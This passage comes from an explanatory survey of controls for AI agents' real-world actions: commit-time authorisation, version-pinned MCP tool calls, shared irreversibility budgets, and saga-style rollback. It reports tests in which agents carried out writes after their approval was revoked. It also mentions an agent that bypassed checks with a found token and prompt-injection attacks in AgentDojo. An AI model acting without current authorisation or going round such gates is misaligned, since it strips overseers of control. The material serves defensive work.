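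The objection is much weaker for the reporting database. The scale-down affected the deletion by removing a Pod, which the cluster's records can establish without any estimate of what influenced the model. The audit log can show that the agent scaled the database to zero, and the claim's timestamp can show that the claim became unused moments later. With those two records and the volume's reclaim policy, a gate could detect that the deletion would destroy a disk that had been in use until the agent's change.

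## Why can an action that was safe when checked be unsafe when it commits?

Suppose an agent checks at 10:00 that a manager has approved restarting the company's web shop, and sends the restart command at 10:20. If the manager withdraws the approval at 10:10, the restart is unauthorised, although the approval was valid when the agent checked it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, and it is much older than agents. For instance, an attacker might swap a file after a program has checked that it is harmless but before the program opens it.

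The agent in the last section needed two steps to destroy the reporting database, but one step can be enough if somebody else changes something between the check and the commit. Agents make that gap longer. An ordinary program may write a few milliseconds after it checks, but an agent can work for seconds or hours from information it read earlier, as Salas points out, and a person who has to confirm the action may be away. In that time, the approval can lapse, the resource can change, or an update can change what the tool does.

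### Two approvals, neither of them good enough

Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which an agent is preparing to change the status of support ticket 42. Suppose the change is to close the ticket. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Then the customer adds that the fault has come back, which moves the ticket to version 8. A second manager reads version 8, gives approval 4, and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

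| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, for version 8 |

A program that checks each fact separately will close the ticket. It looks for a live approval and finds approval 3, then looks for an approval that names version 8 and finds approval 4. Both facts are true and current, but nobody currently approves closing the ticket as it now stands.

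Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorisation, prevents this by requiring one complete justification at the moment of the commit. If *J* stands for a justification and *f* for a required fact, the rule is

∃*J* ∀*f*: *J* contains *f*, and *f* is true now.

Every required fact must hold in the same justification (∃*J* ∀*f*). The faulty program reverses the quantifiers (∀*f* ∃*J*), so each fact can come from a different justification.

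A justification can have up to five parts. It always needs a live approval for this exact effect and a request that matches what the approval covers. Depending on the policy, it may also require that the facts behind the approval (such as the ticket's version) still hold, that any earlier steps are finished, and that the task has not been cancelled. Each part is labelled with the justification it belongs to, so a program can't combine parts of approvals 3 and 4. If a third manager approves the closure at version 8, the agent can go ahead, because one valid justification is enough.

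CommitGate, the system that applies this rule, gets signed statements directly from the services that own the facts. The agent can pass along a justification's name but can't write or alter the statements. CommitGate first looks for a complete justification. The sink, which makes the change, checks again as it writes, because an approval could lapse in between.

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to verify that a sink following this rule never commits without a complete and current justification. The proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact, that the services make honest statements, and that no effect bypasses the sink. He showed two approvals being mixed only in cases he constructed, so it is unknown how often this happens in practice.

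### Approvals that didn't cover what ran

Other approval failures have happened in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. In one, OpenClaw would still run a command the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten the script that the command ran. In another, a queued action could still run after the operator had tightened the policy.

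In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product executed, so nothing had to change after the check for the action to be unsafe. For example, one approval window left out some of the command's arguments, so the user approved less than the program ran. Rechecking the same approval later wouldn't help, so the program has to compare the approval with the exact request, which commit-time authorisation also requires.

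The advisories show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and this may partly reflect how many advisories each product publishes.

### Do agents notice that permission has lapsed?

An agent could avoid some of these failures by checking again before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that required writing to small local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

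The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised change. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless the table gives another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused many of its runs as possible cyber misuse.

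The first column makes the models look worse than they were. When the test silently withdrew an approval, the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal it, so every completed task counted as a violation. But in 14 of the 36 runs, those tools would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14 runs and Sonnet in nine, so the agents could have been better informed without any new tools.

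A notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models, but it has to arrive before the write. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation, so the notice came too late. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

A benchmark that compares only the final database can't detect this kind of failure. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the permission just before the first write. Four of the five models still made the change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full marks every time.

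### Twelve revoked releases

Another test used OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents. The agents fixed old bugs in a real software library, tested their fixes and published them. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the release service revoked the approval without notifying the agent. One version of the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state. The other also checked the approval at the moment of publishing.

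With the repository check alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs. This was to be expected, because nothing in that version rechecked the approval. The fixes were good and passed the tests, so an engineer who inspected only the code would have found nothing wrong.

With the approval check, none of the 12 releases whose approvals had been revoked reached production, and all 12 with valid approvals did. After the check refused a release, the agents published to a staging site in 11 runs and stopped in one. They had separate permission for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so this doesn't show that agents find a permitted alternative by themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

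More careful agents wouldn't fix every case, because sometimes the model has no chance to act. LangChain, another agent toolkit, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, and then makes the call without running the model again. Santos-Grueiro changed the ticket or the permission during this pause. LangChain executed all 28 affected writes, but refused all 28 when CommitGate was attached.

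CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program working from the same evidence. On average, CommitGate added less than a millisecond to a full process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. The simpler program also reserved the approval and checked it at the write, so these differences measure only the time added by CommitGate's way of choosing a justification, not the full delay from checking at commit time.

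### When the resource has changed

An approval can remain valid while the thing it applies to changes. The standard defence in web services is the If-Match header, with which the agent sends the version of the record it read, and the service refuses the write if the version has since changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this stopped writes based on outdated versions but not writes whose approval had been revoked, because revoking an approval doesn't change the ticket's version.

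*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a check that covers more than the version. When the system authorises an action, it creates a single-use code from the exact action and the facts that justified it, including who has authority and which policy applies. Just before the action takes effect, the system works out the action and the facts again. If either no longer matches the code, or the code has already been used, the system blocks the action.

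The paper scores such a system with two numbers. The invalid-commit rate is the share of no-longer-authorised actions that the system commits, and valid retention is the share of still-authorised actions that it commits:

ICR = Pr(commit | the state at commit is invalid)

VR = Pr(commit | the state at commit is valid)

These rates are similar to the unsafe-commit rate and the share of legitimate effects retained, but they depend only on whether the action is still authorised at commit time. A harmful action that is still authorised doesn't raise the invalid-commit rate.

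Shu took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, and used a program to change the circumstances after authorisation. After the changes, 4,403 of the actions were no longer valid.

| What the system checks at commit | Invalid-commit rate | Valid retention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it relies on the earlier check | 100% | 100% |
| The action only | 60.5% | 100% |
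| The authority and other facts only | 39.0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 100% |

The first row is true by definition, because a system that never rechecks can't detect a change. The middle rows are more informative. A system that rechecks only the action will catch a payment to a different account but miss a revoked permission, while one that rechecks only the permission will catch the revocation but miss the different account. The valid cases also included changes irrelevant to the action, so the full system wasn't simply refusing whenever anything changed. But the changes were artificial, and Shu designed both the changes and the system.

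Shu's system did less well on tests written by other people, the developers of a rival system called CONTINUITY. Shu's system allowed all 700 harmless actions, but it let an invalid effect through in 640 of 2,560 attacks (25%). CONTINUITY let none through, though its own developers wrote the tests. Most of the 640 failures involved facts that Shu's system didn't record, such as where a piece of data had come from. The result may slightly overstate the system's performance, because Shu revised it after an earlier run on the same tests.

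A commit-time check also doesn't replace defences against a manipulated agent. In 2,847 AgentDojo runs with attacks, the agents completed 80.6% of the users' tasks and 1.6% of the attacks succeeded, both with and without Shu's check. If an attacker persuades an agent to do something it has permission to do, and the permission doesn't change, the action is still authorised when it commits.

### Reject and rerun

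An agent may spend an hour on a contract before the legal department changes the rules, leaving its proposal out of date. Salas argues that when a system detects this, it should reject the proposal and have the agent redo the affected work, rather than patch the old proposal and treat it as current.

The method, called optimistic concurrency control, comes from databases. Each program works without locking the data, and if something it has read changes before it writes, the database cancels its attempt and the program starts again. In Salas's version, an agent's proposal lists the facts, policies, models and tools it depends on. The central service compares this list with the current state. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and returns the reason and the current state. The agent discards the old attempt, loads the new information, and goes back to the last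 point that the service still accepts.

A change elsewhere in the company doesn't matter if the proposal doesn't depend on it. In one test, an agent checked a new supplier's legal identity and tax papers, and then the tax rules changed. The system repeated the tax check under the new rules and kept the result of the legal check. This worked in all three runs, but Salas wrote the scenario and marked the dependencies himself. In a real company, somebody would have to know that a tax rule affects one check and not the other.

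Rerunning also takes time, and an agent on a long task in a busy system might be rejected repeatedly. Salas suggests notifying agents of relevant changes early, or splitting the task into shorter stages, so that they lose less work when rejected.

### When the tool means something else

A tool can change even when the approval and the resource stay the same. An MCP call doesn't normally identify which version of the tool description the model read. If an operator replaces the server before the call runs, the new server receives the same call and may interpret it differently.

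Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. A call to create a repository can omit the privacy setting, in which case version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose an agent reads version 1.4's description and correctly omits the setting. If the operator returns to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval, the same call would create a public repository, which could expose the company's code.

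Kim and Kang found a similar change in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure. One of its tools creates a Redis database and has a setting for whether the database accepts connections from the public internet. Leaving the setting out turns public access off in the preview release beta.32 but on in beta.31. They tested the same call with 30 resource names, and each time beta.32 sent a request with public access off and beta.31 sent one with it on. They captured the requests on their own machine, so no real database was exposed. Their evidence is these tests and a change in Microsoft's code whose title is about disabling public access by default.

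In both examples the newer version is safer, so the danger comes from going back to the older one. This happens when an operator undoes a faulty update, or when old and new copies of a server run side by side and a call reaches an old one. An ordinary update can also cause the failure, though Kim and Kang's evidence for this comes from an artificial tool they built to test it. The tool's update changed the default recipient of a message. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each call using the old description, and the tool changed while the call waited for permission. All 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient.

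An agent can protect itself against changed defaults by always stating the setting. A call that asked for a private repository got one from both GitHub versions. Stating the setting doesn't help if the server's code changes in some other way. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server with a read-only mode, let a command change the database in that mode, while version 0.22.6 refused it. In another server, a security fix changed how a tool handled a dangerous argument but left the tool's description the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the difference.

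### Tying a call to the server it was written for

Kim and Kang propose a method called formation-consistent dispatch, where "formation" is the moment the model writes the call. The software running the agent records the tool description the model read and the exact server version and configuration behind it. It sends the call to that version as long as it is available.

The record can also name one replacement version, but only if the software adds it when the model writes the call. Before adding it, a program works out what the call would do on the replacement and compares that with what the user allowed. The replacement can take over only after the operator has fully retired the original version and no calls are still running on it. A final check confirms the server's identity just before the call takes effect. Another replacement approved later can handle new calls but not this call.

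Kim and Kang compared this with simpler rules for calls left waiting when GitHub's version 1.4 was retired and only version 1.3 remained. They tried one call that asked for a private repository and one that left the setting out, three times each.

| Rule | Explicitly private calls completed (of 3) | Calls without the setting completed (of 3) | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
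| Block the whole older release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow the whole older release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The method kept the three safe calls and stopped the three that had changed meaning. Six calls are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why it helps to judge each call separately rather than the release as a whole.

Someone first has to write a profile of the tool, specifying what each supported kind of call can do. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, each for a single function of one product, and tried them on 32 releases. The profiles handled 29 without release-specific changes. The other three, all releases of DBHub, contained reorganised code and needed manual review. Writing and maintaining profiles for thousands of tools would be a lot of work, and if a profile leaves out an effect, the check can pass a call it should have stopped.

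The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call between cloud machines. With 32 calls running at once, the system handled 62.7% as many calls as a system without the checks. The delay hardly matters for an agent that waits several seconds for a model's answer, but a busy service might need more machines.

### How often do MCP servers change?

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in a public MCP registry in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, so their versions could be compared.

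Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their description, software package or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, which in this study means that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. That is about 3,600 servers, or 17% of the whole registry. In 370 cases (4.2% of the 8,900), the server kept its name but moved to a different host, so calls under the same name would go to a different machine. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine moves, but a takeover would look the same in the registry.

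These figures don't measure how often a tool's meaning changes. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had their description rewritten at some point, and the new text may only have corrected a spelling mistake. The figures can also miss real changes in behaviour, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. The GitHub example, where a default changed inside one tool, might not appear in this data.

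Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. A company that inspects a server once and then accepts its updates automatically may soon be using a version it hasn't inspected. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that clients warn the user when a server's host or package differs from the one first accepted.

### Facts that nobody listed

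All of these methods depend on a list of facts to check. If the list is too short, a harmful action passes. This is why Shu's system failed on a quarter of the outside attacks while working as designed. Salas's service has the same problem because it detects changes only in the dependencies listed in the proposal. For the reporting database, a policy might check that the user still wants lower costs and that nobody has edited the volume claim. Both could be true at the commit, and the disk would still be lost, because the list doesn't include whether the finance team needs the data.

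If the list is too long, the system refuses valid work. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain test, each approval applied to one version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. With all five models, an agent's own writes also invalidated approvals. When a person approved two writes to the same ticket at version 7, the first write created version 8 and made the second approval out of date. Refusing the second write is needlessly strict if it only adds a comment, but asking again may be sensible if the first write reassigns the ticket to another department.

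### Services that can't check and write in one step

Checking again just before the write narrows the gap between check and write but doesn't close it. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro kept approvals in one service and tickets in another. A program that checked both services and then wrote caught approvals revoked before its second check, but not those revoked between that check and the write. Only the service that makes the change can combine the check and the write, and only if it has access to the approval. An outside email provider, for example, normally can't look up whether a company's manager still approves a message.

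For separate services, CommitGate uses a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact change, which expires after a fixed time, and the ticket service uses up the permit as it writes. This limits the gap but does not close it. If a permit lasts ten seconds and the manager revokes the approval after two, the agent can still make the change for about another eight. A shorter permit is safer, but it may expire before the agent can use it. On a desktop computer with 16 simultaneous requests, almost none finished within a 0.1-second limit, mostly because of delays in the program sending them.

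Competing requests to change the same resource cause refusals no matter how long the permit lasts. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket, one succeeded, which immediately made the other 15 requests out of date. Refusing them was correct, but each of those 15 workers has to read the ticket again and may need a new approval.

The checks also cannot stop an effect that bypasses them, such as the PocketOS agent's direct call with a token it had found. Salas tested this by letting agents make eight changes with their own credentials. The central record contained none of them. Comparing that record with a complete log from the outside service revealed all eight within about an eighth of a second, but only after they had happened.

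When the central service is down, the safe course in Salas's design is to pause. Agents can keep working on proposals but can't commit anything until the service is back, so even a valid, urgent repair has to wait. Letting local machines decide in the meantime brings back the risk of acting on old information. When Salas tried this with a machine whose clock was too far off, the machine made a change about 26 milliseconds before the scheduled switch to a new release.

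## Why can many permitted actions together exceed what anyone approved?

If a company has fifty agents and a gate checks each agent's orders separately, the gate can correctly approve every order and the company can still spend far too much. This can happen even when every permission is still valid and no agent makes a mistake. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues more generally that actions can each pass their own check and together break a wider rule, even when they belong to separate runs. The last two sections dealt with one task and one effect, but here the harm is in the total across all the agents.

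### Fifty buyers and one price alert

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order and has a limit on how often it can order. The company as a whole tolerates up to $250,000 in potential losses per trading day, after cancellations, refunds and other recovery.

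On an ordinary day the agents buy independently, and the company stays well within its tolerance. Then a supplier's prices jump, all fifty agents receive the same alert, and for each of them it makes sense to buy now. If every agent places one order at its limit, as the rules allow, the company has bought 50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million of goods. In the paper's simulation, a company recovers three-quarters of a purchase's value on average, so it would expect to lose about $625,000, or two and a half times what it tolerates. If the rules allow each agent two such orders that day, these figures double.

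### One balance for the whole fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an irreversibility budget, a running account of possible losses that trusted software keeps for all of an owner's agents. Sahoo (2026) had already used the term in *The Controllability Trap* for a cap on the summed irreversibility scores of military agents' actions. When the total reaches the cap, the agents pause for human approval.

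The software charges each effect *e* to the account before the effect commits. If *L*(*e*) is the loss that remains after recovery, the charge is a quantile of *L*(*e*):

*c*<sub>γ</sub>(*e*) = the smallest amount *x* for which Pr(*L*(*e*) ≤ *x*) ≥ γ.

With γ = 0.95, the charge is an amount that covers the loss 95% of the time. In the simulation, that amount is 52% of the purchase's value *v*, so *c*<sub>0.95</sub>(*e*) = 0.52*v*.

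Suppose an agent wants to place a $50,000 order. The charge is 0.52 × $50,000 = $26,000, although the average loss on such an order is only $12,500. The software checks the balances of the agent, its workflow, and the owner. If all three have room for $26,000, the software reserves that amount in each of them in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last of the budget. If any balance lacks room, the software doesn't send the order. Once the order commits, the reservation becomes a confirmed charge. If the agent cancels the order or successfully compensates for it later, the software refunds the charge.

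Nine such orders use $234,000 of the owner's $250,000. The software rejects a tenth because it would bring the total to $260,000, though the remaining $16,000 would still cover an order of about $30,700.

The company could try to get the same protection by giving each agent a fiftieth of the budget. Each would then have $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600, but a typical order in the simulation is about $15,000. Most orders would fail even when the other agents were buying nothing. With a shared balance, agents that need to buy can use what the others leave.

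The software, not the agent, sets the charge for each request. It uses the tool, the address and the form of the request to work out what kind of effect the request would have, and charges anything it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. Splitting an order doesn't lower the charge, because ten orders of $5,000 incur the same total charge as one of $50,000.

### Three hundred simulated runs

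Each run of the simulation has 1,000 time steps, during which the fleet of agents normally proposes about 25 purchases in total. For 50 of those steps, an alert makes each agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase, which adds roughly 125 proposals.

With individual limits alone, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded it, which puts the true rate below 1.3% at the 95% confidence level. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also varied the number of agents and kept the tolerance at $250,000:

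| Agents | Loss with individual limits (1 = tolerance) | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 1 | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The figure rises from 2.4 to 48 only because a thousand agents are twenty times as many as fifty, and the loss grows in proportion to the fleet. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate losing more than $250,000 a day. But someone would have to remember to revise the limits whenever the fleet grew, and individual limits don't ensure that anyone does.

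The budget's perfect record isn't surprising either, because the researchers drew the charges from the same distribution as the losses. The figure of 0.48 follows from the charge of 52 cents per dollar of purchases. The average loss is 25 cents per dollar, so when the account is full, actual losses come to about 0.25 ÷ 0.52 = 48% of the budget.

In another test, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual limits. All of it went through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through.

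A simpler option is a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the company's tolerance. When losses were visible immediately, this worked fairly well, and final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses became visible 50 steps late, they ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, barely better than with no breaker, because the burst of buying was already over when the breaker tripped. The delayed case seems more realistic, since a company may learn only weeks later how much of a purchase it can get back.

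### Purchases the budget refuses

The budget allowed all routine purchases before the alert, but only 14% of the purchases that the alert caused. Once the budget was spent, ordinary purchases also had to wait for the next period. If the alert is right and prices keep rising, the company will pay more later for some of the refused orders, and the simulation doesn't include that cost.

A bigger budget allows more purchases but weakens the protection. When the budget was twice the tolerance, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance. A budget of half the tolerance still allowed 93% of routine purchases.

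The company can also let a person approve exceptions. When an approver could allow up to 50 purchases per period, 93% of the purchases after the burst went ahead, adding $75,000 of exposure. The study doesn't count this as overspending because someone approved it. That is fair if the approver looks at the total, but if they judge each order separately, the total can again exceed what anyone approved.

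Separate budgets for each workflow keep one group of agents from using up everything. When a rogue workflow shared a single account with an innocent one, the innocent one completed 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. The budget does less against an attacker who spreads purchases over time. One who spread them over three periods got 72% of them through, because the account reset each period.

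### When the charge is wrong

The software guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. Actual losses stay within it only if the charges are right, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways for them to be wrong:

| What goes wrong | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers carry the label "refundable" | 77% |
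| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software corrects the charges five steps later | 39% |

Charging too much is safer but can make the system useless. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through.

The drop in recovery is the most worrying case, because the event that makes all the agents buy may also make their purchases hard to reverse. If the price jump turns out to be brief, all fifty agents are left with overpriced goods, and a supplier facing fifty cancellations may refuse them all. For the nine orders of $50,000, the account shows $234,000, but with only a quarter of the value recovered, the average loss is 9 × $37,500 = $337,500. The software has to notice the drop almost at once, because a correction that came ten steps into the 50-step burst was no better than none.

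Labels are also likely to be wrong even without an attacker. The design doesn't let agents label their own effects, so it relies on people to label them correctly. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry of real tools, a reviewer agreed with the draft label for only about half of the tools checked.

The quantile can hide rare disasters. Suppose a deletion costs nothing 96% of the time and $1 million the other 4%. Its 95% quantile is zero, so the account would charge nothing for it, no matter how many agents did it. If fifty agents each made one such deletion and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one $1 million loss would be 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that quantiles don't add up well and mention expected shortfall as an alternative, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, here $800,000. It seems the better choice for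 irreversible effects, which are often rare and severe.

Some losses can't be measured in dollars. The paper allows for separate budgets for money, data and downtime, but the simulation used only money. It also left out refunds of charges, so it probably overstates how many purchases the budget would block. A real company would have to estimate how much of each kind of effect it could recover, and it may have few past cases to base those estimates on.

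Nobody has tested the budget on working agents with real suppliers. The researchers timed only the accounting, and a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds in one machine's memory. A real system would have to save each entry and coordinate between machines so that two machines couldn't spend the same money. Like the commit-time checks, the account would not include any purchase that bypassed it.

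### Do agents really act together?

This matters much less if agents rarely act at the same time for the same reason. To check, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the tool calls had an external effect, such as a payment or a deletion. Across 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, they found that the task largely determined which effect occurred, far more than chance would explain.

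This is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that receive the same customer request should act alike, and fifty purchasing agents with different product lines don't have the same request. The AgentDojo runs are a better comparison, because the agents had different tasks but read the same malicious instruction. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, the same external effect appeared in 84% of runs on average, and in at least 48% for every instruction. That is surprisingly high, since only 1.6% of attacks succeeded in Shu's AgentDojo runs. The recorded runs may come from models more vulnerable to these attacks, or the study's broad categories, such as "send" and "create", may have matched effects that had little to do with the attack.

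The runs also took place separately in simulated environments, so they can't show a burst of simultaneous purchases or how much money a company would get back after one. The paper's conclusion that shared triggers are "the common case" goes too far, though it is plausible that agents will often react alike, especially if they run on the same model. All the models in Bansal and colleagues' market were biased towards first offers, which suggests that agents can make the same bad choice even without an alert.

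### Spare capacity in Kubernetes

According to Help Net Security's *Komodor unveils Klaudia AI extensibility framework to power multi-agent incident resolution* (2026), one vendor already offers more than 50 specialised agents for finding and fixing faults in Kubernetes and related systems. Suppose a company has a cluster of 12 machines and needs nine of them in its busiest hour. Four agents work for different teams, and each is allowed to remove one idle machine to save money. If all four do so on a quiet Sunday, the company has only eight machines on Monday morning, when it needs nine.

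The company can reverse the removals by renting machines again, and an autoscaler may do this automatically, but that doesn't recover the orders customers couldn't place on Monday. The harm also builds up differently than in the purchasing example, because the first three removals do no harm and the fourth causes an outage. Assigning the same fixed amount of harm to each removal would therefore be wrong for all four. It would be simpler to count the three spare machines and make each agent reserve one before removing it, so that the fourth agent is refused.

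Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes a shared allowance of this kind for Pods, the PodDisruptionBudget. An application's owner can use it to require, for example, that at least two of three Pods stay available. The limit applies to evictions, which are requests to remove a Pod, usually to empty a machine for maintenance. With that limit, if one agent evicts a Pod, Kubernetes refuses a second agent's eviction until a replacement is ready. The budget's record resembles the purchasing account. Kubernetes' *PodDisruptionBudget* lists one field for the number of evictions still allowed and another for evictions that the API server has processed but the responsible controller hasn't yet observed.

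An agent can bypass this budget by deleting the Pod or its Deployment directly. Scaling the Deployment down should also bypass it, because a controller then deletes the surplus Pods directly. The budget also covers only one application and doesn't keep any machine free. In Kubernetes' own example, an administrator empties one of three machines and starts emptying a second. A replacement Pod then has nowhere to run, and the administrator can't continue without adding a machine.

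*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match, CloudWeaver, which coordinates agents using the same cloud account. It reserves capacity, such as processor quota or network addresses, before forwarding a request to the provider, so that agents can't together take more than is available. To protect the spare machines, it would also need a rule about how many must remain. The researchers tried CloudWeaver on six Azure requests from three sessions, and all six succeeded. When they sent independent requests in parallel without it, one failed because two changes to the same network happened at once. The test therefore didn't show how CloudWeaver handles a shortage of capacity.

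No test published in 2026 seems to have measured what happens when several agents each remove spare capacity. The closest work treats this as a design problem. *ARBITER* (2026), which describes an automatic repair system for Kubernetes, requires repairs to respect quotas and disruption budgets and not to trigger further repairs. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) warns that badly coordinated controllers can issue conflicting scaling operations, and *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) notes that Kubernetes' existing autoscalers work largely independently. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster. Both agents did their jobs correctly, but the result was bad because of the order of their reads and writes, not the total of what they changed.

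The missing case wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could give several agents the same cost-cutting instruction on a copy of a cluster, let each remove what its own permissions allow, and then send the copy a busy day's traffic or switch off one of its machines. Repeating the test with a shared minimum would show how many outages the minimum prevents and how much it reduces the savings.

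## Can effects be held back until they are checked, or undone afterwards?

A gate decides about an action before it happens. Software can also hold an effect back until it has checked the whole task, or let the effect happen and undo it if something goes wrong later. Few researchers have worked on undoing effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information, permissions and commitments between sessions, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It includes effects on outside systems among the things such an agent must track. The survey describes the 435 works as a map of the field and not a complete count, and companies may have undo features that no paper describes, like the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard.

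### Running the steps backwards

Most attempts to undo an agent's work derive from the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *SAGAS* to keep long database transactions from blocking shorter ones that need the same data. The steps of a saga commit separately, so other transactions can run between them. If the saga can't finish, compensating steps amend the work already committed.

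If the last step of a four-step saga fails, the database compensates for step three, then step two, then step one. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that opens a customer account and places an order from it has to cancel the order before it can close the account.

*SagaLLM* (2025), by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies the idea to groups of agents carrying out a shared plan. The system keeps a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. When an operation fails, the graph shows which other operations need compensation. SagaLLM also stores information that a model tends to lose during a long task, such as the reasons for a decision and the details needed for later compensation (a booking number, for example). A separate check validates each logged step.

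Kang and colleagues tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM alongside their own gate on the τ²-bench customer-service tasks. The adaptation raised the average reward in seven of the 18 combinations of model and domain, compared with eight for the gate. With Qwen3.5-27B, the adaptation lowered the retail reward from 0.383 to 0.193. Because the test didn't use the original SagaLLM and the reward doesn't measure how often a compensation worked, the result gives little evidence about whether sagas are good at undoing harm.

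A saga cannot recall a sent email. Suppose an agent books a holiday, emails the confirmation to the traveller's family, and then finds that the flight booking has failed. It can cancel the hotel and send a correction, but a relative may already have booked a flight to join the traveller. Sending the email last avoids this problem if an earlier step fails visibly. The family could still receive a duplicate email if the email step times out and the agent sends the message again, or an outdated one if somebody else changed the booking after the agent read it.

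### Atomix's travel booking

Mohammadi and colleagues combine compensation with holding effects back in Atomix, their runtime for agents' tool calls. Their main example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. All four calls belong to one transaction, and each passes through an adapter, a short piece of code between the agent and the tool. The adapter specifies which resource the call affects, how Atomix can recognise a repeated call, and what kind of effect to expect.

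While the agent works, Atomix records everything it reads and every effect it requests. The three reservations go through immediately, and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations. The adapter holds the email, and the agent gets a reply that it is queued.

Once no calls are running, the coordinating software seals the transaction so that nobody can add another read or effect to it. If one arrives late anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, a transaction could gain an effect on an unchecked resource after Atomix had approved it.

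A sealed transaction then waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished. Atomix gives pieces of work increasing numbers, and *e*(*T*) is the highest number among the reads and effects of transaction *T*. Each resource *r* has a frontier, a number that the coordinating software raises only once all work with lower numbers on that resource is finished. The transaction may commit only when

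frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or affected.

This means that nothing that started earlier can still change anything this transaction relies on. Suppose the booking is transaction 7, and another agent's transaction 5 is still changing the same hotel reservation. The hotel's frontier can't go above 5, so the booking waits. Once transaction 5 finishes, the frontier can rise to 7. Atomix then checks whether the reservation has changed since the agent read it. If it has, Atomix aborts the booking and starts again with the new information. Transactions that don't involve the hotel don't have to wait for it.

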